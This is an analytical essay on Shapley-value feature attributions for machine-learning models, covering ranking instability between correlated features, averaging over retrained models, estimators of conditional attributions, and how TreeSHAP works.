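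The true attribution to $x_1$ is always zero, so 0.674 is simply the size of the noiseless model's attributions to $x_1$. The true attributions to $x_2$ have a size of about 0.69, which suggests that this model moved nearly all the credit from $x_2$ to $x_1$. (Miroshnikov and colleagues say that it treats the two features similarly, but an even split would give gaps of about 0.34, as at the noise level of 0.001.)

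Grouping works here because the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ always come from the same row, so the calculation never combines conflicting values. Since $x_3$ is independent of the pair, filling in either group at random creates no unrealistic rows. The marginal and conditional attributions of the two groups are therefore equal, so the limit for conditional attributions also applies to marginal ones.

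This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce the effect, but not that the effect is usually so large. The researchers deliberately made the dependence extreme, and they found smaller differences in credit card default data. The more recent *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), which also concerns boosted trees, examines disagreement between equally valid models and describes instability as especially acute for correlated features. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), even a new random seed can change which feature ranks first.

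Attributions can also vary while the model stays the same, because most programs estimate them from random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that, on a diabetes dataset, two runs on the same model gave the same top three features in 77.0% of comparisons for marginal attributions and 83.9% for conditional ones. An analyst comparing two models should therefore first repeat the calculation on one of them.

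### Do different mechanisms deserve different explanations?

Defenders of marginal attributions can reply that $f_0$ and $f_1$ are different models. If the sensor for $x_2$ breaks and sends only zeros, the output of $f_0$ in the first table falls from 2.6 to 1.6, while that of $f_1$ stays at 2.7. An engineer needs an explanation that distinguishes these models, and the conditional attributions barely do. Miroshnikov and colleagues also regard sensitivity to the model's structure as a property of explanations that are true to the model, rather than a defect.

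The reply works when someone has to explain one particular model. In a talk, Miroshnikov (2024) gives the example of lenders in the United States, which must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. One model made that decision, so the reasons should describe that model.

It works less well once the lender retrains. Suppose $f_1$ rejects an applicant, who learns that $x_1$ was the main factor and works on improving it. If $f_0$ has replaced $f_1$ by the time the applicant returns, the same improvement in $x_1$ raises the score by only half as much. Both explanations were accurate when the lender gave them, but the applicant could not have known that the first would soon be out of date.

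The reply is also weak if two models differ only on impossible inputs, as with the yes/no copies, because both models would give every real applicant the same score.

For a scientist who wants to learn about the data, it is arbitrary whether training produces $f_0$ or $f_1$. Yet the marginal attributions for one model would suggest that $x_2$ matters as much as $x_1$, and those for the other that $x_2$ doesn't matter at all. Conditional attributions avoid this because they are nearly the same for all models whose predictions come close to the true expected outcome, whatever the models' internal structure.

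## Can a ranking of correlated features be both stable and true to the model?

Reports on a model often give only the order of its features' importance, such as income, then debts, then age. When two features carry much the same information, retraining can reverse their order. For example, marginal attributions for the nearly identical models $f_a = (1+a)x_1 + (1-a)x_2 + x_3$ rank $x_1$ above $x_2$ if $a$ is positive and below it if $a$ is negative. In May 2026, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads published a theorem about such reversals in *The Attribution Impossibility*.

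### The theorem and its proof

Let $\phi_j(f)$ be the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as the average absolute size of its Shapley values. The theorem concerns three properties of a ranking:

- **Faithful:** it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f)$.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** it puts one feature above the other in every pair, without ties.

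If two models $f$ and $f'$ give $j$ and $k$ opposite orders, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to both models. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose $\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f)$ and $\phi_k(f') > \phi_j(f')$.
2. A complete ranking puts one of the two features on top, say $j$.
3. A stable ranking then puts $j$ on top for $f'$ as well.
4. But a ranking that is faithful to $f'$ puts $k$ on top. (If $k$ was on top in step 2, the contradiction comes from $f$.)

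Caraker and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The impossibility comes almost entirely from requiring stability. If the ranking may differ between models, an analyst can sort the features separately for each one, and the result is faithful and, barring exact ties, complete. A single fixed list can't be faithful to both $f$ and $f'$, because $f$ requires $j$ above $k$ and $f'$ requires $k$ above $j$. Under these definitions, the contradiction arises without completeness. Completeness matters only on a weaker reading, where a faithful ranking may leave a pair undecided but must not contradict the model. The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose depends on this weaker reading because it reports ties. In an appendix they concede that demanding one constant ranking makes the problem "trivially impossible".

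The proof doesn't use correlation or accuracy, but both affect whether the models people actually train will disagree. Suppose two features, $j$ and $k$, are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns leaves the joint distribution of the data and the outcome unchanged. Then swapping the two inputs in any model that relies more on $j$ gives an equally accurate model that relies more on $k$. If the training procedure treats all columns alike, it produces the two orders equally often, so any fixed ranking of the pair is wrong for half of the models. This is why Caraker and colleagues call the ranking a coin flip. They state the result for correlated features, but the symmetry argument also applies to two independent features with the same effect.

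Most pairs are not exchangeable. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap between two features' importance over many retrained models, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that gap. The flip rate is the share of models that put the pair in the less common order, so it can't exceed 50%. If the gaps are roughly normal, the flip rate is

$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It is 16% when $\Delta = \sigma$ and 2% when $\Delta = 2\sigma$. Correlation raises $\sigma$. In a linear regression on $n$ rows with two standardised features, the variance of the difference between their estimated coefficients is at least $2s^2/(n(1-r))$, where $r$ is the correlation and $s^2$ the variance of the noise. Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.95 multiplies this limit by 20, so features need a much larger difference in effect to keep their order.

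### How uneven is the split between correlated features?

Boosted trees are a likely place for reversals, because each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Caraker and colleagues argue that the feature the first tree happens to choose keeps an advantage. If $j$ and $k$ have variance 1 and correlation $r$, the part of $k$ that $j$ can't predict has variance $1 - r^2$. They assume that the splits then go to $j$ and $k$ in the ratio $1 : (1-r^2)$, and that a feature's attribution is proportional to its number of splits. It follows that

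$$\frac{\phi_j}{\phi_k} = \frac{1}{1-r^2},$$

which grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1. They compared this with the split counts of XGBoost models, each with 100 trees, trained on 2,000 rows:

| | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.9$ | $r = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
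| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The formula overstates the imbalance about fivefold for one-split trees at $r = 0.95$, and almost eightfold for trees of depth 3. One reason is that a single split captures only part of a feature's information. For a normal variable, splitting at the median captures a fraction $2/\pi$ of the variance, or about 64%. Caraker and colleagues therefore give a corrected formula, $1/(1-\alpha r^2)$, and a fitted $\alpha$ of 0.60 reproduces the measured ratio of 2.16 well. Unlike the original ratio, the corrected one has an upper limit, which is 2.75 for $\alpha = 2/\pi$. For the deepest trees, the ratio is 2.23 even at $r = 0.3$, so something other than correlation must cause most of their imbalance.

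The assumptions themselves are also questionable. The derivation reduces the value of $k$ for its overlap with $j$ but doesn't reduce the value of $j$, even though the first tree has used up part of that too. The Lean proof can't check this step because it takes the split counts as axioms.

The same three researchers tested the mechanism more directly in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. In a group of five equally important features, a single model concentrated more of the importance on one feature as its number of trees grew. When they averaged the attributions of separately trained models with the same total number of trees, the concentration stayed flat. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between repeated runs. At $r = 0.9$, one model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, and the averages scored 0.977. The early advantage can't be the whole explanation,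 because the large model was also less stable at zero correlation (0.955 versus 0.973) and predicted less accurately.

A random forest trains its trees independently, so a feature's advantage in one tree does not carry over to the next. Caraker and colleagues argue informally, without testing it, that exchangeable features should therefore receive nearly equal numbers of splits, with the ratio's distance from 1 shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ trees. The order can still flip between forests, for example if the ratio is 1.01 in one and 0.99 in the next, but the flip matters less when the counts are so close.

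They also state that Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group at any positive correlation, which would make the ratio infinite. This is an idealisation, which they didn't test either. Let $y = x_1 + x_2$, where both features have variance 1 and correlation $r$, and let Lasso minimise

$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - b_1x_1 - b_2x_2)^2\bigr] + \lambda\,(|b_1| + |b_2|).$$

For $r$ below 1 and $\lambda$ below $1 + r$, the solution is $b_1 = b_2 = 1 - \lambda/(1+r)$. With $r = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.19$, Lasso keeps both features with a coefficient of 0.9 each, so their ratio is 1. In small samples, chance differences and a strong penalty can still remove one.

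### How often do rankings flip?

The clearest example in *The Attribution Impossibility* comes from a breast-cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 patients. The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order had a flip rate of 48% across 50 XGBoost models. The average area and average number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their flip rate was only 2% because their importance differs. In LendingClub loan data, none of the correlated pairs was unstable, not even the borrower's age and length of credit history, which have a correlation of 0.86.

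Of the 435 pairs in the breast-cancer data, 162 had a flip rate above 10% when each model used a different split into training and test rows. With a fixed split, the number fell to 102. If XGBoost doesn't sample rows or columns at random, it returns the same model for every seed, so the order can change only when the data or the settings do.

Flips in local attributions can affect what a lender tells applicants. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five income features, such as salary and bonus, correlated at 0.7. They trained 25 models, and the main reason for rejection depended on the model for 43% of the rejected applicants.

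To estimate how common instability is, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. A dataset counted as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models ranked the pair in the opposite order from the rest. By this criterion, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest, partly because datasets with more features have more pairs that could qualify.

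The survey is good evidence that reversals are common, but 68% is not a conservative lower bound, as Caraker and colleagues call it. Their reason is that the test misses many unstable pairs, since a pair with a true flip rate of 10% has only a 32% chance of producing three dissenters. (They also give the power as about 60%, which is the figure for a true rate of 15%.) But pairs can also qualify wrongly. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% produces three dissenters 7.5% of the time, so if a dataset has 30 such pairs that vary independently, there is a 90% chance that at least one will qualify.

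Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees. Across 20 networks trained on the breast-cancer data, 380 of the 435 feature pairs had flip rates above 10%, and the rate for perimeter and area was 40%. To see how much of this came from estimating the Shapley values by sampling, the researchers repeated the calculation 20 times on one network. Only 47 pairs then had flip rates above 10%, and perimeter and area never changed places. Most of the instability therefore came from retraining. Near-duplicate features can't explain all of it, because only 21 pairs have a correlation above 0.9.

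### Do conditional attributions escape?

Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking based on conditional Shapley values can also flip if the two features have equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. The proof again swaps the two inputs.

Their experiment provides little evidence about the conditional value function. It compares two modes of the SHAP software, but the mode meant to represent conditional attributions fills in absent features from background data, as the marginal function does. The researchers warn that this isn't a definitive test. The results are also inconsistent. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the coefficients, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

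A ranking also doesn't show the size of a reversal, which can be much smaller for conditional attributions than for marginal ones. An example is the pair of models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, where the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99. Marginal attributions give everything to $x_1$ in the first model and everything to $x_2$ in the second. By Rozenfeld's formula, the conditional attributions in the first model are $2x_1 - 0.99x_2$ and $0.99x_2$, with standard deviations of 1.03 and 0.99. In the second model, the two standard deviations are swapped. The order flips under both methods, but each feature's conditional importance changes by only about 4%, in keeping with the limit that Miroshnikov and colleagues proved. If the features are exact copies, their conditional attributions are always equal, so they tie in both models.

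### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy is to train $M$ models separately, average their attributions, and report a tie where the models don't support an order. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* turns this into a procedure called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP):

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with random settings, letting each tree see only 10% to 50% of the features.
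2. Keep the models whose validation scores are close to the best.
3. From these, choose up to 30 that differ most in the features they use.
4. Compute the marginal Shapley values of each chosen model and average them.

DASH's extra steps often add little. In linear simulations at a correlation of 0.9, DASH and a plain average over models with different seeds were equally stable (about 0.977), while the best single model scored 0.958. The gaps were larger on the breast-cancer data, where the single model scored 0.376, the plain average 0.862 and DASH 0.925, but a random forest scored 0.922 without any such procedure. With a non-linear outcome and a correlation of 0.9, the single model scored 0.811, the plain average 0.857 and DASH 0.887.

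Averaging over models doesn't remove the effect of the particular data sample. In an experiment that varied both, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in a single model's importance scores and the data for 38%. For DASH, the choice of model accounted for 16% and the data for 74%.

To decide which pairs to report as tied, an analyst can divide the average gap between two features by its standard error:

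$$Z = \frac{|\bar\phi_j - \bar\phi_k|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}.$$

Caraker and colleagues recommend starting with five models and treating a pair of features as unstable if $Z$ is below 1.96. With so few models, a pair of exchangeable features will exceed this threshold by chance about 12% of the time. A faster screen compares how often the trees of a single model split on each feature. On the breast-cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable, but it missed almost three-quarters of the unstable pairs.

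DASH also reports a Feature Stability Index, the standard deviation of a feature's attributions across models divided by its average importance. High values are supposed to reveal correlated features. But in the simulations, the index ranked features in almost exactly the reverse order of their true importance at every level of correlation, including zero. The simulations couldn't show whether the index detects correlation, because all the groups in a dataset were equally correlated.

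The number of models needed follows from the flip rate. The average gap over $M$ models has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt M$, so two averages come out in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$. Keeping this below 5% requires

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For an easy pair with $\Delta = \sigma$, three models are enough. For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, $\Delta$ is about $0.15\sigma$, so the formula gives about 120 models. The measurements roughly agree with the formula. Averages over 25 models still had a flip rate of 30%, against a predicted 23%. The reported rate for 50 models is zero, apparently because the researchers had only 50 models and so could form only one average.

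Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ from five models. For a pair like this one, that estimate of $\Delta/\sigma$ has a standard error of about 0.45, three times the ratio's value. If the features are exchangeable, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models will stabilise the ranking, because an average is as likely to favour one feature as the other. The general claim that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1% is therefore wrong. In the paper's own comparison of three boosting programs, the worst pair still had a flip rate of 48% after averaging over 25 models, and for such pairs only reporting a tie gives a stable answer.

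### What does the average describe?

Averaging attributions over retrained models describes the training procedure rather than the deployed model. Suppose a lender deploys the model $2x_1$, but retraining would have produced $2x_2$ half of the time. The average divides importance equally between the two features, but the deployed model ignores $x_2$, so a rejected applicant who improves $x_2$ gains nothing. Caraker and colleagues accept this limit and present DASH as a way to audit explanations while a single model stays in use. For debugging that model, they recommend reporting its own attributions with a warning about instability.

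The lender could instead deploy the average of the models' predictions. Shapley values are linear in the model, so if all the calculations use the same background data, the average of the models' local attributions equals the attribution of the averaged model. The explanation would then be true to the model in use and would change less with retraining, but the lender would have to run many models for each prediction.

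Caraker and colleagues argue that if a stand-in for a protected attribute is correlated with another feature of similar importance, whether a fairness audit flags the stand-in is a coin flip. The same distinction limits this conclusion to audits of separately trained models. Two auditors who examine the same deployed model will rank its features in the same order, apart from sampling error, and that model may really use the stand-in more than a retrained version does.

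Stability also does not make a ranking correct. In the linear simulations, DASH's "accuracy" measured agreement with a standard that divides importance equally within each correlated group, so a model that relied on only one feature in a group counted as less accurate. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) reports tests in which the true drivers of the outcome were known. Even with mild dependence between features, explanation methods often ranked one of the top three drivers far down the list or outside the top ten.

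### Answers that are not a single ranking

The theorem covers only fixed rankings, and Caraker and colleagues exclude probabilistic rankings, intervals and sets from their classification of possible methods. An analyst could report that perimeter ranks above area in 52% of retrained models. That statement is the same whichever model the lender deploys, contradicts none of the models, and is more informative than a tie. Another option is a partial order, which puts one feature above another only if all the good models agree. Caraker and colleagues credit this idea to Laberge and others (2023).

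Fokkema et al. (2023) suggested a similar solution to a different conflict. They proved that no method that returns a single attribution can both always point people to a change that would alter the decision and be robust, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the attribution. One of their suggestions is to return several attributions.

### An impossibility that does not need correlation

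Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general negative result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024). For moderately rich classes of models, methods that are linear and "complete", such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Completeness here is another name for the efficiency axiom and has nothing to do with ties. Shapley values are both complete and linear, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to summarise the result as a proof that the two properties can't coexist.

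Even with a single feature, an attribution may not show how changing the input would affect the output. The input $x = 1$ receives an attribution of 2 in both Kumar and colleagues' model $2 - (x-1)^2$ and the model $2x$, but raising $x$ would lower the first model's output and increase the second's. This problem doesn't involve correlation or retraining, and averaging over models wouldn't solve it.

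*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves its own impossibility theorem and contrasts it with this result. The result from Bilodeau and colleagues requires complex functions with many linear pieces, whereas the *Sum-of-Parts* theorem applies to very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The paper also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features.

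## How well can conditional attributions be estimated?

Conditional attributions change little between models that make similar predictions, but this guarantee applies to their exact values, which an analyst can only estimate. Unlike the marginal value function, the conditional value function needs a separate distribution for every coalition of features. Excluding the empty and full coalitions, that means 254 distributions for 8 features and 16,382 for 14.

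The obvious estimate of $v(S)$ is the model's average output over the training rows that match the known values. But matching rows run out quickly. If each known feature rules out nine rows in ten, 1,000 rows shrink to 100, then 10, then 1. (Correlation slows this down, because rows that match on one feature tend to match on others.)

*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where only one row is left. The model is $f = 10x_2$, and the two features are independent and standard normal. One of 100 rows has $x_1 = 5$, far from all the others, and $x_2 = 1$. Because no other row has $x_1 = 5$, the estimate of $v(\{1\})$ is this row's output, 10, although the true value is 0. So $x_1$ receives an attribution of 5, half the prediction, instead of 0.

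### Sampling the absent features

Practical estimators avoid exact matching. Monte Carlo methods draw many plausible values for the absent features, run the model on each completed row and average the outputs. The simplest of those that Aas and colleagues proposed in 2019 assumes that the features follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. With two features, if $x_1$ is known, the method draws $x_2$ from a normal distribution with

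$$\text{mean } \mu_2 + r\,\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}(x_1 - \mu_1) \quad\text{and variance } \sigma_2^2(1 - r^2),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the features' means and standard deviations and $r$ is their correlation. For standardised features with $r = 0.9$ and $x_1 = 1$, the draws have mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.44, whereas the marginal method would use 0 and 1. With more features, matrices replace the numbers, but one set of means and covariances still supplies the distribution for every coalition. The analyst estimates them from all the rows, so it doesn't matter how few rows match a particular case.

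The other Monte Carlo methods assume less:

- The **Gaussian copula** method converts each feature to a bell-curve scale by rank, applies the same formula, and converts the draws back. This copes with skewed features but not with every form of dependence.
- The **nearby-rows** method gives each training row the weight $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $D$ measures how far its known features are from the case at hand. A small $\sigma$ relies on a few close rows and gives noisy results. A very large one weights all rows equally, which brings back the marginal method.
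- **Conditional inference trees**, which Redelmeier and others applied to this problem in 2020, split the training rows by their known features. The method then draws the absent values from rows in the same final branch as the case. It needs a new tree for every coalition.
- A **variational autoencoder** is a neural network that learns to generate realistic rows. The version for this task trains with randomly chosen features hidden, so a single network can fill in any coalition.

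### Predicting the output directly

Regression methods estimate $v(S)$ directly by predicting $f(x)$ from the known features, without modelling the absent ones. This works because the conditional expectation minimises the expected squared error.

An analyst can train a separate regression for each coalition or a single one for all of them. For the single regression, each training row appears once per coalition, with zeros for the absent features and extra yes/no columns that mark which features are absent. This turns 1,000 rows into 254,000 if there are 8 features and 65.5 million if there are 16.

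Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2024) compared the speed of the two families in *A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations*. To explain 250 predictions with 8 features, the Gaussian method ran the model 15.9 million times and took 37 minutes of processor time. One set of separate regressions, once trained, took half a second.

### From a wrong fill-in to a wrong attribution

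Let $\varepsilon(S)$ be the error in the estimate of $v(S)$. The prediction itself is known exactly and the average output almost exactly, so with two features the error in $\phi_1$ is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[\varepsilon(\{1\}) - \varepsilon(\{2\})\bigr],$$

and the error in $\phi_2$ is its opposite. Equal errors cancel, and unequal ones move credit from one feature to the other. In the example with the outlier, $\varepsilon(\{1\}) = 10$ and $\varepsilon(\{2\}) = 0$, so 5 points move from $x_2$ to $x_1$. The total stays correct however bad the estimates are, which means that attributions adding up to the prediction are no evidence of accuracy.

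Zhao and colleagues split the error in two. Write $\hat v_n$ for the estimate from $n$ rows and $\hat v_\infty$ for what the same method would give with unlimited data:

$$\phi(\hat v_n) - \phi(v) = \bigl[\phi(\hat v_n) - \phi(\hat v_\infty)\bigr] + \bigl[\phi(\hat v_\infty) - \phi(v)\bigr].$$

They call the first part observation bias, which comes from having too few rows, as with the outlier. The second, structural bias, comes from wrong assumptions, and more data can't remove it. Suppose again that $x_1$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and that $x_2 = x_1^2$, so their correlation is zero. Let the model be $f = x_2$. The Gaussian method treats $x_1$ as uninformative even though it determines the output. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the correct conditional attributions are ⅙ each, but the Gaussian method gives 0 and ⅓ with any number of rows. More flexible methods reduce structural bias, but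 they need more data to keep observation bias small.

Zhao and colleagues looked for both kinds in 2024, using bike-rental data with 11 features and census data on income. They trained a classifier to recognise unrealistic rows. It flagged 54% of the rows that the marginal method creates from the bike data and 45% of those from the census data, though these shares depend on the cutoff chosen for the classifier.

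They also tested a single neural network that estimates $v$ for all coalitions. The census data included working hours per week and a deliberate duplicate, working minutes per week. The correct conditional attributions of duplicates are equal, but the network's were not, so at least one was wrong even though nobody knows the true values. In another test, they added a pure noise feature that was usually near 0 but near 10 in one row out of a thousand, or about 15 of the 15,379 bike rows used for training. Its correct attribution is always zero, but the network gave it high attributions when it was near 10.

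### Tests with known attributions

When researchers generate the data themselves, they can compute the true conditional attributions and measure how far each method's results are from them.

In 2019, Aas and colleagues began by testing estimation methods on three features whose pairwise correlations ranged from 0 to 0.98. For a linear model with normal features, the marginal method performed worse than all the others once the correlation exceeded 0.05. When the features formed two separate clusters, the nearby-rows method performed better than the Gaussian method.

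Their hardest test had ten features. A shared random factor made them skewed, heavy-tailed and dependent, and a boosted-tree model predicted a step-shaped function of nine of them. The mean absolute errors of the attributions were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Nearby rows | 0.307 |
| Nearby rows for up to three known features, Gaussian for more | 0.199 |

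The combination works well because many rows still match when only a few features are known. A shortcut for tree models meant to account for dependence scored 1.181, no better than the marginal method.

In 2024, Olsen and colleagues compared more methods, using eight normally distributed features and 1,000 training rows. The correlation between neighbouring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and it was weaker between features further apart. The Gaussian methods were the most accurate for most models, as expected when their assumption is true. When the features were skewed and heavy-tailed, the Gaussian method did worse, and the autoencoder ranked second to a method that assumed the correct distribution.

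Separate regressions improved as the correlation rose, because the known features then carry more information about the absent ones. The marginal method did well when the features were uncorrelated but was often the worst at a correlation of 0.9. It compared better with the other methods when there were only 100 training rows, too few for them to learn the dependence well. The same cases tended to be difficult for every method, and they often lay at the edges of the training data.

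Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, repeated one of the most demanding of these simulations with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes the rows of a new table as part of its input and makes predictions without further training, so an analyst can run a separate regression for every coalition without training hundreds of models. At correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, TabPFN was more accurate than the conditional trees and the autoencoder, but less accurate than the Gaussian methods, which again assumed the correct distribution.

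### Tests on real data

The true conditional attributions are unknown for real data, so both studies scored methods by the average squared difference between the prediction $f(x)$ and the estimate of $v(S)$, over all coalitions and test cases. This score equals the squared error of the estimate plus a constant, the part of the output that the known features leave undetermined. It can therefore rank methods, but it doesn't show how close the best one is to the truth. In the simulations, methods with low scores tended to give accurate attributions.

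The table gives the scores for four datasets. The abalone dataset, which contains measurements of shellfish, has an average feature correlation of 0.89. The average is 0.35 for diabetes and 0.20 for red wine.

| Method | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10) | Red wine (11) | Census (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
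| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate TabPFN | 1.136 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

(The Gaussian method can't handle the categories in the census data. The TabPFN row is for the version with extra training on real tables.)

TabPFN had the best scores for abalone and diabetes, where the models being explained were smooth. The wine model was a random forest, whose output changes in steps, and there separate forests had the best scores by a wide margin. Olsen and colleagues had already recommended in 2024 that the regression be of the same type as the model being explained.

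Olsen and Christensen say TabPFN is only slightly worse where other methods beat it, but the wine data don't support this. The unknown constant can be at most about 0.071, the best score, so TabPFN's squared error must be at least 1.8 times that of the forests. An older version of TabPFN scored 0.145, the same as the marginal method.

TabPFN's speed is a clearer advantage. On a version of the abalone data with an eighth feature, it took 4 minutes and scored 1.142, while the autoencoder took almost 12 hours and scored 1.180. On the census data, it took three days, compared with 35 days for a tree-based method. TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the others on ordinary processors, so the times are only roughly comparable. TabPFN must run once per coalition to score this well. When the researchers instead gave it the full table and marked the absent features as missing, its abalone score worsened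 from 1.136 to 5.074.

The *shapr* package provides most of these estimators and measures for comparing them, so an analyst can try several on the same model before choosing one. Almost all other packages compute only marginal attributions.

### Confidence intervals

A good average score gives no margin of error for a particular number. In September 2026, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* introduced confidence intervals for a global measure, which divides the variance of the model's output among the features. The method works as follows:

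1. Divide the rows into three parts, and fit a Gaussian copula on two of them.
2. For each row in the third part, use draws from the copula to estimate how much each feature reduces the squared difference between $f(x)$ and $v(S)$, averaged over 30 random feature orders.
3. Repeat this for the other two parts, and average over all rows.
4. Calculate the margin of error from the variation between rows.

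Random error in an average of 20 draws would inflate the squared differences. The method therefore splits the draws in half, calculates the difference separately for each half, and multiplies the two differences instead of squaring one.

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The paper tested this on the model $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ with five normal features and 500 rows, where only $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated:

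| Correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals for $x_1$ that contain the true value | 92% | 97% | 93% | 73% |
| Intervals for $x_2$ that contain the true value | 95% | 90% | 78% | 68% |

In a further test at a correlation of 0.9, more data made the problem worse: the share for $x_1$ fell from 76% with 500 rows to 46% with 2,000. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of estimating conditional distributions when features are nearly collinear.

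A simpler explanation is the random choice of orders. At this correlation, $x_1$ contributes 8.41 if it comes before $x_2$ and 0.76 if it comes after, so each order gives a result 3.825 above or below the average. If all the rows in a part share the same 30 orders, as the paper's formula suggests, the 90 orders alone produce a standard deviation of $3.825/\sqrt{90}$, or about 0.40, however many rows there are. With 2,000 rows, the actual standard deviation was 0.46, while the method reported 0.15. Using more orders might therefore fix the intervals. The paper's tests with 60 orders used only independent features, for which the order does not affect a linear model's attributions.

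A wrong copula also biases the estimates. The paper proves that this bias is at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed dependence is from the true one. In a test where low values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ occurred together more often than under a Gaussian copula, the estimate was 0.11 too low for $x_1$ and 0.09 too high for $x_2$. The intervals contained the true value in 80% of repetitions for $x_1$ and 88% for $x_2$.

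### Where the evidence stops

The tests with known attributions use at most ten features, and the scored tests on real data use at most 14. Aas and colleagues' 2019 mortgage-default example had 28 features but no measure of accuracy. The continuous features in the 14-feature census data are only weakly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.06. None of these benchmarks has both dozens of features and strong dependence, a combination that is common in practice.

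The most accurate methods are not the easiest to extend to more features. Each added feature doubles the number of separate regressions, which leaves the autoencoder and the single regressions for larger problems. The autoencoder did well on the census data. Single regressions were generally less accurate than separate ones, and several ran out of memory on the census data because the table for all coalitions had 491 million rows. The confidence-interval method avoids listing every coalition, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of features. For more than a few hundred features, its paper recommends attributing importance to groups of correlated features instead.

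## Why are large models that are not trees hard to explain?

The exact Shapley values of a model with 20 features depend on the value function for $2^{20}$ coalitions, about a million. If an analyst estimates the marginal value function from 100 background rows, which supply the values of absent features, each coalition takes 100 model runs. Explaining a single prediction then takes about 105 million runs. With 60 features, there are more than $10^{18}$ coalitions, too many to evaluate one by one.

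The second obstacle is that the distribution of the absent features is unknown. Chen and colleagues sort 24 algorithms by how they deal with each obstacle. Conditional attributions face both obstacles, while marginal attributions avoid the second.

### How trees avoid listing coalitions

A decision tree makes a prediction by following a path of yes/no tests on single features down to a leaf, which holds the output. A path with six tests involves at most six features, even if the data contain thousands. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, and Shapley values are linear, so software can compute Shapley values for each tree separately and add them up.

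Under the marginal value function, a feature that a tree doesn't use is a null player for that tree. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, give the example of CatBoost, a boosting program that applies the same test across each level of a tree. At the recommended depths of 6 to 10, a tree uses at most ten features and has at most 1,024 relevant coalitions. Conditional attributions don't allow this shortcut, because an unused feature can still receive credit.

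TreeSHAP doesn't list coalitions at all. Its "interventional" version computes marginal attributions by comparing the case with one background row at a time. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, proved that it works by treating a tree as the sum of its paths. For each path, a feature can play one of these roles:

- **Needed:** only the case passes the path's tests on this feature, so the feature must be known for the prediction to reach the leaf.
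- **Blocking:** only the background row passes them, so the feature must be absent.
- **Irrelevant:** both pass, so the feature makes no difference to this path.

If neither passes, no coalition reaches the leaf and the path contributes nothing. Otherwise, let the path have $a$ needed features, $b$ blocking features and the output $c$ at its leaf. Each needed feature receives

$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!},$$

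and each blocking feature loses

$$c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}.$$

The first fraction is the probability that, in a random order, a needed feature comes after all the other needed features and before all the blocking ones. Adding that feature then switches the prediction to this leaf.

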